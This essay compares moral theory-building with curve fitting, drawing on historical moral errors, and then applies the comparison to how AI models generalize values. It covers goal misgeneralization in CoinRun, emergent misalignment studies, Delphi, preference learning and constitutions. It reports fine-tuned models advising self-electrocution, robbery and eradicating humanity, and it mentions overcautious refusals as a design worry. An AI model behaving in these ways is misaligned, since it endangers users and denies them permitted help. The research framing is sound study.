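Kant's own principle could have led him to Mill's conclusion decades earlier. In 1785, he wrote that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and others, as an end and never merely as a means. The principle refers to persons and does not mention sex. Yet in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that a husband's legal authority over his wife does not conflict with the equality of the partners, because he considered the husband naturally superior.

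Powers uses attitudes to marriage in Kant's time as an example of moral overfitting. People around Kant thought it unremarkable, or even right, that marriage was unequal. A philosopher who took their verdict as data could fit it by adding to the general principle a clause about husbands' superiority. That clause would also excuse unequal pay and the exclusion of women from public life, so the mistake would spread to new cases. Powers argues that even if Kant could not see that the verdict was wrong, he could have become suspicious of the clause because it made a general principle more specific and more flexible. She does not claim that Kant actually reasoned by adding such a clause.

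Kant may instead have applied a sound principle to a false description of women. He based the husband's authority on a supposed greater ability to promote the household's common interest. If he sincerely believed this, he may have added no exception to the principle. Refusing to add exceptions would not have protected him from relying on a false description, because prejudice can distort the descriptions of cases as easily as the verdicts about them.

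### When conscience is wrong and sympathy is right

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) examines people whose moral principles conflicted with their sympathy for others. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim, a slave, run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him because he believes he is helping to take the property of a woman who never harmed him. He sets out in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when Jim calls him the only friend he has, Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, and Huck lies to protect Jim, but he believes he has done wrong through weakness.

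As Bennett points out, all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Only a feeling holds him back. This is a problem for anyone who wants to fit principles to verdicts, because Huck's verdict about the case agrees with his principle, and both are wrong. A record of only his considered judgments would leave out this feeling, which was his one correct response. Some readers of Twain think Huck's feeling for Jim is already a moral perception. If so, it could count as data even though Huck would not have called it a judgment.

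Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, felt a similar conflict and resolved it the other way. In a speech to SS generals about the extermination of the Jews, he praised them for having seen hundreds of corpses lying together and having "remained decent fellows". He thought they had a duty to kill despite their human feelings. Bennett reports that Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to this conflict.

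Himmler's principles applied only to the interests of people he considered of his own blood, so a critic could blame their narrowness rather than his reliance on principle. That explanation fits Bennett's third example, the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, less well. Edwards argued from the principle that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, which is simple and covers everyone. He reasoned that because God is infinitely excellent, any crime against him is infinitely bad and deserves eternal torment. Edwards also seems to have felt no conflict, since he expected the saints in heaven to rejoice at the sight of the damned.

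Courts and governments have also extended general principles too far. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the state to sterilise people in its institutions whom it considered "feeble-minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. He added that a state that can ask its best citizens to die in war can ask for smaller sacrifices from others. Holmes extrapolated from the minor injury of vaccination to the permanent loss of fertility. Revulsion at the result would have been a good reason to doubt the principle, but it was not the prevailing response. Many educated Americans supported eugenics, so the principle and a large body of opinion were both wrong. The historian Paul Lombardo later documented that Carrie Buck, the woman in the case, had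 no inherited mental defect.

Bennett concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies. He cites the poet Wilfred Owen, who went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier but, after seeing men die in agony, rejected the principle that it is sweet and right to die for one's country. But Bennett does not think people should always follow their sympathies. A mother may have to hand her frightened child to a doctor even as the child clings to her. He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, even though pity for particular victims might have turned a soldier into a pacifist. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry, depressed or indifferent. Like Rawls, he leaves people to decide in each conflict whether the principle or the sympathy should give way.

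### What turned opinion against slavery

European traders shipped about twelve million Africans across the Atlantic between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*. Moral objections existed long before the trade ended. According to Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade*, the Puritan Richard Baxter said that slave traders were "fitter to be called devils than Christians", and Samuel Sewall published America's first antislavery tract in 1700. Yet most Christians in the early eighteenth century accepted slavery. The preacher George Whitefield deplored the cruelty of slave owners in the American South while owning more than fifty slaves.

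John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was a devout Christian when he captained slave ships. He had no moral scruples about the slave trade until abolitionists began to challenge it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on moral progress with his story, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. In her view, powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right until social movements oppose them and build institutions based on different norms. Anderson (2015) holds that arguments such as the Golden Rule mostly failed against biases that racism and inequality had entrenched.

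Anderson compares moral inquiry to scientific inquiry and recommends two methods, reducing bias and trying out new ways of living. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she applies both to the aftermath of slavery. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to experiment with free labour, and freed people fought over its terms. Defenders of slavery had often predicted that freed people would not work without compulsion, which these experiments could test. But a planter might judge the result by the size of the sugar crop, while a freed family might judge it by whether they could farm their own land. Anderson thinks systematic bias is more likely to be corrected when everyone affected helps to design and interpret such experiments.

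Her argument makes sense in statistical terms, because slave owners' errors about slavery were correlated. When enslaved and freed people forced others to listen to them, they supplied judgments that were not biased by the owners' self-interest. Philosophers can't get the same benefit by inventing new cases for one another if they all have similar backgrounds.

Other accounts give principle a larger role. Cambridge Papers attributes much of the change to Christian conscience. According to the Revolution 250 Podcast, the historian Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital* combines economic, moral and religious causes. On this account, the American Revolution brought together latent ideas, and opposing the slave trade gave Britons a way to recover their moral standing. Brown also told 80,000 Hours that people in many civilisations questioned slavery and that slaves periodically attacked it, but that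 the first lasting movement against it arose in eighteenth-century Britain. He infers that abolition was not inevitable, because if it had been, independent movements should have appeared in several places.

The arguments against slavery were available long before most people acted on them, which counts against the claim that moral argument was enough to end it. Argument may still have been necessary, since a necessary cause can be present for years before its effect. Contention was not enough either, since slaves had rebelled many times before without starting a lasting movement for abolition. The abolitionists needed a principle to explain why slavery should end for everyone, not only for the slaves who had managed to escape. One historical change, however large, is too little evidence to separate these causes with much confidence.

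Even if contention was the main cause of people changing their minds, it might not have justified the new view. Someone can be persuaded by a boycott and later find that a simple principle explains why the boycotters were right. In curve-fitting terms, Anderson's evidence is mainly about where to find better data, while Bentham's examples are about what to do with the data we have.

### Inferring present errors from past ones

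Beckstead notes that people in the past made widespread and correlated moral errors about women, slaves, ethnic minorities, gay people, animals, prisoners and many others, even when they were very confident. He infers by induction that we make similar errors today, including on matters we feel sure about. This is part of his case for relying more on priors.

One objection is that past errors came mostly from ignorance of facts, and we now know much more. Beckstead agrees that knowing more should reduce error but doubts that it removes most of it. He cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that people tend to reach moral judgments through unconscious emotional processes and find reasons afterwards. When science disproves an excuse such as "animals don't feel pain", people can find another. It would also be surprising if ours were the first generation to have nearly all the relevant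 facts. And people may ignore facts that are easy to look up. Typical Americans believed that about 20% of the federal budget went to foreign aid and wanted to cut it to about 10%, when the true figure was below 1%.

Beckstead also doubts that philosophical training protects people from moral error, because Aristotle endorsed slavery, Martin Heidegger was a Nazi, and David Hume and Karl Marx wrote racist passages. Kant defended harsh views about women, homosexuality, and children born outside marriage, though Mill did much better on several of these subjects.

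An anti-realist could object that people in the past may have made few errors by their own standards. If morality consists of what people would prefer after ideal reflection, a slave owner who would still have approved of slavery after such reflection was not mistaken. Beckstead replies that it is independently plausible that past societies made serious moral errors, so a moral theory's inability to explain those errors counts against it.

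A further objection is that the old errors were self-serving prejudices, which are no evidence about theoretical subjects such as population ethics. Beckstead answers that neglect of future generations fits the old pattern, because it benefits people alive now at the expense of people who cannot defend themselves. This is a good reply about future generations, but it narrows the induction. The errors on his list nearly all concern groups with little power, so they give us strong reason to distrust verdicts that favour the people making them over others who cannot object. They give much less reason to distrust the verdict that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five, since that verdict protects a person whom the surgeon could easily overpower. The historical record therefore supports a high error rate for only some kinds of verdict.

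### How far to trust the historical record

People remember Bentham and Mill partly because their conclusions were later accepted. Suppose 100 thinkers used a principle to reach an unpopular conclusion, and 20 of them were right. If later generations remember 15 of those 20 but only five of the other 80, three-quarters of the remembered cases will be successes, although only one in five of the thinkers was right. Nobody has counted the actual failures in history, so the actual success rate is unknown.

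Even the successes are hard to credit to a particular principle. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen was a utilitarian like Mill, but his *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) attacked Mill's arguments for liberty and for the equality of women. Mill's conclusion may have owed as much to his factual beliefs, his character and his friendships as to utilitarianism.

We also use our own verdicts to decide who was right. A devout European of 1400 would have seen the same history as decline. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson proposes judging a change by the process that produced it instead. If people changed their minds because they learned something or corrected a bias, we have some reason to call the change progress without assuming that the new verdict is correct. This test could count against a change we like or in favour of one we dislike, so it does more than restate our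 opinions. But people who disagree about morality will often disagree about what counts as a bias. Bentham thought that disgust at sex between men distorted judgment, while many of his contemporaries thought it showed sound judgment.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has tried to turn this history into advice, which he calls "future-proof ethics". He wants to make decisions that will still look good after much more moral progress. He suggests relying on a few principles that people can examine closely, weighing everyone's benefits and harms consistently, and counting any being that can feel pleasure or suffer. He does not fully endorse the resulting system, and he keeps separate personal rules against deception and breaking his word.

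Bentham's early conclusions are part of this approach's appeal, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Bentham applied his principle to sex between men nearly two centuries before English law changed, so the later change tested the principle on new data. Someone who picks the same principle today already knows how opinion changed. They pick it partly because it agrees with modern opinion about slavery, women and gay people, so that agreement is no longer a test. Questions that remain open, such as how much the suffering of farmed animals matters, could provide a new test, but only if later generations judge them better than we do.

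## Training experiments on how AI models extend narrow lessons about values

Researchers can train an AI model on chosen cases and observe what it does in cases of another kind. They can retrain it as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun history with different moral judgments. *Value generalization* is the way an AI system extends the values it learned in training to situations that weren't in its training.

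Training a neural network resembles fitting a moral theory to verdicts. Training fixes how the network behaves in some cases, but many different sets of values would produce the same behaviour in those cases. Which set the network carries into new situations depends on the learning method, including its simplicity bias, and on what the network learned earlier. A philosopher's prior plays the same role in choosing among moral theories that fit the same verdicts.

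### The agent that went right

In the clearest early example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more reward. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, usually going straight past the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

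"Go right" was a very simple rule that fitted every training case, but it was the wrong rule. During training, it earned exactly as many points as "get the coin", so the likelihood ratio between the two rules was 1, and adding similar levels could not have changed it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a model tends to learn a substitute goal when that goal depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended one.

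Even the test scores can make the mistake look like partial success. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023), trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. That was only slightly more often than a baseline that moved and jumped rightwards at random, which got it in 55.50% because the coin often lay in its path.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a set of 100,000 levels, an agent that only went right would miss the coin in about 890 of those 2,000 levels, if it hit the coin by accident as often as the random baseline did. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Similarly, a few cases where moral theories disagree can be more useful than thousands where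 they agree.

### Emergent misalignment

Language models have much richer earlier training than a game-playing agent. In *pretraining*, a model learns to continue text from an enormous collection, and its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues named this effect *emergent misalignment*.

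The frequency of the broad misbehaviour depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that secure code did not produce it. In the most informative control, the user requested insecure code for educational purposes. The misbehaviour largely disappeared even though the code was nearly identical, so the model must have been learning something besides how to write insecure code.

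OpenAI researchers then showed that flawed training data other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Misalignment appeared even when only 25% of the health answers were wrong, though with code it took 75%.

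### Why a narrow fault spreads

One explanation is that the model already contains characters who would behave this way. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into about 2.1 million *features*, each a direction in that activity that tends to correspond to a concept. Of the features that became more active after training on bad advice, the most influential responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it, along with their other habits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the same idea to AI assistants in general, describing an assistant as roughly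 a character that later training has drawn out of the model and refined.

Bayes's theorem shows how this could work. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a malicious author, and that a malicious author is ten times as likely as a helpful one to answer a request with insecure code. After three independent examples the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asks for insecure code for a course, a helpful author would supply it too, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. An author who is decent about everything except code would also fit the insecure examples perfectly. Only the prior counts against this author, since such people are presumably rare in pretraining text.

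Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He had the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. He then blocked the directions that carried this difference while fine-tuning the model on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, whereas blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the reckless directions to the model without fine-tuning it produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

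This is good evidence that the directions matter, but blocking them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so Nadaf did not show that a model could learn the narrow fault without the broad one. His own fine-tunes on code also failed to reproduce the original result for the educational control. Insecure code led to misalignment in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers and educational code in 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original order. The Bayesian explanation predicts more misalignment from insecure code, so it is at best incomplete for this model.

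Models seem to learn at least some of the characters in pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found single features that could raise misalignment to as much as 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

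However, a pretrained model's tendencies only weakly predict how it will misbehave after later training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' harmlessness scores before and after this training on each of 1,414 everyday questions. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning mostly wears away earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning also caused broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests and so had little safety training to lose.

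Training itself may favour the broad lesson. Zhang and colleagues found that the more closely a model fitted the narrow data, the more broadly misaligned it usually became. They varied how the learning rate changed during training, but found no run that learned risky financial advice equally well with much less misalignment on other subjects. They also cite Anna Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment is a more efficient and stable solution than misalignment confined to one subject. If so, a learning method with a simplicity bias would tend to reach the general solution, just as philosophers prefer a general reason over pinpoint exceptions.

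These explanations are compatible, since a villainous persona the model already has could be the general solution that training reaches most easily. But Domingues and colleagues point out that each account rests on different models, data and training methods, so we can't use the existing results to choose between them. Some results also don't fit any of the accounts neatly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people on a question-and-answer site. The lowest-rated answers did more harm, but even the highest-rated ones caused some broad misalignment.

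### Answer length and a single score

Some apparent lessons about values depend on irrelevant features of the examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round could misalign the model again.

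The original misalignment reappeared in these experiments, so answer length does not account for it. But the result casts doubt on how easily models recover. Wang and colleagues had reported that 120 examples of secure code restored a misaligned GPT-4o. They used a different model and different data, so length may not have affected their result, but it would be worth checking. A person reading the financial advice would treat length as a minor detail, but it varied with safety, so a learning method could use either one.

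Most studies also measure emergent misalignment with a single rate, which can hide what has changed. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 test items that scores eight behaviours separately, among them deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. If r is how often a model shows a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is how often it does so afterwards, the score is

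(r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A model that deceives in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards scores 0.5, because its deception rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points.

They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18 on the new scale. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Susceptibility also varied, from an average score of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's score may partly reflect lost ability, because the model also did worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen's may be low because the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of the network. Still, a narrow fault does not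 spread in the same way, or to the same extent, in every model.

### Lessons that stay narrow

Training on insecure code can affect a model's behaviour far beyond code, but developers who try to teach good values can have the opposite problem, a lesson that does not spread far enough. Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, has found that training on demonstrations of good behaviour is often insufficient. The lesson may affect only situations like those demonstrated, even when it was meant to apply everywhere. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the company's researchers increasingly need to study a model's internal workings to anticipate how training will shape its alignment.

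Training may make whichever change fits the examples most easily, which could explain both failures. The easiest way to fit thousands of pieces of bad advice may be to strengthen a villainous character the model has already learned. But a model that already behaves acceptably in most of the demonstrated situations may need only a small local adjustment to fit the rest. This is a conjecture, and it would be wrong if good characters turned out to be as easy to strengthen as bad ones.

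### Are these overfitting and underfitting?

Testing on hidden data, the usual check for overfitting, would miss all three failures if the hidden cases were of the same kind as the training cases.

| Training | Rule that fits the training cases | Result on hidden cases of the same kind | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin always at the right-hand end | Go right | Gets the coin | Runs past the coin |
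| Insecure code | Act like a malicious assistant | Writes insecure code, as in training | Gives harmful advice |
| Demonstrations of good behaviour, if the lesson stays narrow | Behave well in situations like these | Behaves well | Behaves much as before |

The CoinRun agent, then, extrapolated wrongly, but in the strict sense it neither overfitted nor underfitted. It did not memorise errors, and it missed no pattern in its training data, because nothing in the data distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

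Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments does show underfitting. They trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese placed at random in a region around that corner. "Go to the corner" no longer matched all the training cases, but unless the region was quite large, the agents still relied on location and missed a real pattern in the data.

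"Overfitting" partly describes the other two failures. A model that behaves well only in conversations that resemble its training has tied a general lesson to incidental details, as the bare list of verdicts about promises did. Emergent misalignment resembles overfitting in that it usually gets worse as the model fits its faulty data more closely. But the usual remedies for overfitting could do harm. More examples of the same kind would not have helped the CoinRun agent, and a stronger preference for simple rules might have made it even more likely to run to the right. If general malice is simpler for a model than malice limited to code, that preference would also encourage emergent misalignment.

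Testing on different kinds of cases is a better safeguard, though nobody can test every kind. Signs inside the model may also help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers to the usual questions still showed no misalignment.

### When an extension is wrong

People often notice these failures because they are surprising, but surprise depends on what the observer expected. Langosco and colleagues offer a stricter test. They compare the *intended objective*, which the designers meant to teach, with the *behavioural objective*, which the agent appears to pursue. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it does badly by the intended objective in a new setting and also satisfies

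p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

Here τ is the system's behaviour. The left side is the probability of that behaviour from a system pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals, and the right side is its probability from a system following a fixed routine. The inequality excludes cases of mere incompetence, such as an agent falling into a pit, in which the agent has not acquired the wrong goal.

This test applies only if the designers intended a particular behavior in the new case. In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues call this misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines rather than yellow things. If the designers had no preference, the choice might surprise them but would not be wrong.

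The designers' intention is not enough to judge whether a model has extended a lesson about values correctly, because the designers may be mistaken. Huckleberry Finn was right to lie to protect Jim, even though by the standard of the people who raised him he had failed to apply what they taught him. A moral realist would judge a model's new behaviour against the moral truth, and an anti-realist might judge it against what people would endorse when calm and well informed.

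An extension of values is wrong when it conflicts with a standard that is independent of the training examples and already gives an answer about the new case. It can be wrong even if it is a reasonable inference from the examples. A model that becomes broadly malicious after training on insecure code may have sensibly inferred what sort of assistant writes such code, but its advice to users is still wrong by the designers' intention and by any plausible moral view.

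Many other cases will be harder to judge. Suppose a model learned from examples about dogs that cruelty is wrong, and then objected to pork. If its designers had meant the lesson to cover only pets, the model would have misgeneralized by their standard. But whether its values were wrong would depend on whether the suffering of pigs matters in the same way, and the designers could not settle that from the examples about dogs.

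## Teaching AI values through labelled cases or stated principles

A designer who wants a model to object to cruelty to pigs as well as dogs can add examples of cruelty to pigs, each labelled "wrong". This is like giving a statistician more measurements. The designer can also state the principle that any animal's suffering matters and have the model derive the verdicts, which is like supplying the equation of the curve. Developers now mix the two methods, partly because they usually teach a network a principle by generating cases from it.

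### Delphi

Delphi, a system released by the Allen Institute for AI in October 2021, learned almost entirely from labelled cases. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Liwei Jiang and colleagues describe training it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. They combined these from four existing collections, which covered social norms, commonsense morality, short moral stories, and biases such as racism and sexism. Paid online crowdworkers had supplied the labels, which the team used unchanged.

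Anyone could type an act into Delphi and get a short verdict. Discover Magazine gave its overall success rate in the headline *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Delphi could also take account of context. It classed ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, and still bad on workdays, but justifiable during a meeting.

Delphi's verdicts on unusual questions were less sensible. According to Nautilus, it rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. When the Carnegie Council asked about spending money on Christmas presents for one's children, Delphi gave favourable verdicts on $15, $15,000 and $15 million, and an unfavourable one only on $15 billion. The verdicts change in the right direction, but few people would set the limit so high. Visitors also got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and a disclaimer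 was added to the website within days. Jiang and colleagues reported that Delphi did poorly on acts that might be illegal, such as running a red light, which being in a hurry should never excuse.

The visitors were looking for failures and shared the most ridiculous ones, so these examples are as selective as the counterexamples critics collect against a moral theory. A system could give these answers and still agree with crowdworkers on 90% of ordinary questions. But people seldom need advice on ordinary questions, and that agreement is only as good as the crowdworkers' judgment.

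Jiang and colleagues said that Delphi described moral judgments and did not prescribe them. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a system that issues moral judgments inevitably creates and reinforces norms. It adds that diverse opinions help describe a society, but that an ethical framework built from all of them would contradict itself. Regina Rini, the philosopher who questioned what order effects show about expert judgment, co-wrote the journal version of the Delphi paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). It opens by noting that millions of people already use AI systems such as chatbots as decision aids. People who use a system that way will probably take its descriptions as advice.

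### Learning from preferences

Chatbot developers collect comparisons more often than labels of right and wrong. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, the *preference model*, learns to give each answer a score. The formula that Kim and colleagues used for decisions to swerve converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. Further training adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Each comparison is a kind of verdict, and the preference model is the curve fitted to these verdicts. Nobody has to write down any values, and *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes a description of them as "determined implicitly via large-scale human feedback".

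*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) tries to recover the principles behind such choices. Given a set of comparisons, the aim is to find the list of principles, c, that does the following:

maximize agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here p_o is the original choices, and p_M(c) is the choices that a language model M makes when it follows the list c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. A language model first proposes candidate principles. The method then groups similar candidates, keeps one from each group, tests those and discards the ones that do badly. The limit n acts as a penalty for complexity. If the best principle were "prefer the longer answer", the developers would learn that the people who made the comparisons tended to choose longer answers.

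Compressing cases into principles can also discard something that people care about. Suppose that in 80 of 100 comparisons, one answer is both more accurate and kinder, and people choose it every time. In the other 20, the more accurate answer is less kind. People choose accuracy in 14 of these and kindness in six, and all six involve someone recently bereaved. The principle "prefer the more accurate answer" matches 94 choices, while "prefer the kinder answer" matches 86, so a list limited to one principle would leave out kindness. Adding a second principle, to prefer the kinder answer when someone is recently bereaved, would match all 100 choices, but the six choices it accounts for could be mistakes. Someone who still has the comparisons can collect more like them to find out, but someone who has only the one-principle list wouldn't know to check.

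A list can reproduce the choices without containing people's reasons for making them. In Powers's terms, it is a moral model, not a moral law. How well it reproduces the choices also depends on M, because another language model might apply the same words differently.

### Constitutional AI

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. As Kundu, Bai and colleagues explain in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), this method replaces human feedback with feedback from AI models that follow a written list of principles. The model being trained first criticizes and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and learns from the rewritten versions. An AI model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and these comparisons replace human ones in reinforcement learning.

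The network therefore still learns from cases, but the labels come from a principle, which changes the kind of error to expect. A tired crowdworker's mistakes are noise, whereas a badly worded principle can mislabel every comparison it applies to, so the errors are correlated.

Kundu and colleagues found that a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity, could replace the list to a considerable extent in the largest models they tested. These models were harmless and expressed no interest in goals such as power, although the principle did not mention power. More detailed lists still gave finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model trained on the general principle was better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human feedback.

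Kundu and colleagues warn that a model has to get the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so it may favour perspectives that are common there, and developers may have trouble noticing this before release. The phrase is as open-ended as the lawyer's "sufficient excuse" for breaking a promise. A trained model gives definite verdicts when it applies such a phrase, but nobody chose those verdicts. The principle can be so short only because the model has already learned an enormous amount about how people use the words, so a constitution's length is a poor measure of how simple the model's values are.

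*C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and evaluate these lists of principles, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows each principle. It also describes an experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed and voted on guidelines that researchers turned into principles. A vote can make the choice of principles fairer, but the model still has to interpret them.

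### Rules and judgment in current documents

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic has since concluded that models can apply broad principles in new situations only if they understand the reasons for what it asks of them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) therefore explains at length the values the company wants its models to have.

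Anthropic gives two reasons for generally preferring judgment to strict rules. The first is that Claude is capable enough to be trusted with judgment, as experienced professionals are. The second is that Anthropic expects good judgment, together with a few well-understood rules, to "generalize better than rules or decision procedures imposed as unexplained constraints". Suppose Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when somebody discusses an emotional topic, even when this would not help the person. That training might teach Claude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to, which could then affect its behaviour elsewhere. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly, makes this worry plausible.

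The constitution keeps rules for situations where mistakes would be very serious, where individual judgment may not be robust, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. It also asks Claude to put human oversight above its other values when they conflict, even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning. It argues that training is imperfect and could give a model harmful values or mistaken views. The model might not discover such a fault by reflection, because the fault could also distort its reflection. This is the problem of correlated error, and outside correction is a way to get evidence that the fault hasn't affected.

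OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on explicit rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes *hard rules*, which users and developers cannot override, from *defaults*, which they can. OpenAI rejects the approach that Kundu and colleagues tested. It does not want its models to pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity on their own, because the company would then be settling moral questions for everyone. OpenAI also doubts that more intelligent models could do without written guidance. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but it does not determine how to trade one value against another.

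In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions give no guidance. Although this sounds closer to Anthropic's approach, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened, because the Model Spec still consists of principles and rules of action while Anthropic's document emphasizes character. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

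### Examples and case law

Principles need cases to settle what they mean. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to assume that people have good intentions, but this leaves open how to treat a request for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. In the example that settles this, the acceptable answer sets out the plan, and the unacceptable one begins by asking the user to justify the business ethically. The Model Spec uses a small number of such examples, usually near a boundary where it would be easy to decide wrongly.

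Examples near a boundary can separate readings of a principle that agree elsewhere, like the randomly placed coins in CoinRun. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October revision do not do this. He says their answers are too overdetermined to teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

OpenAI compares its document to a written constitution together with case law, the past court decisions that guide later ones. A constitution cannot anticipate every dispute, so a legal system also needs rulings on particular cases. Similarly, a panel could rule on disputed AI answers and publish its reasons, and models would follow the closest ruling unless they could identify a relevant difference.

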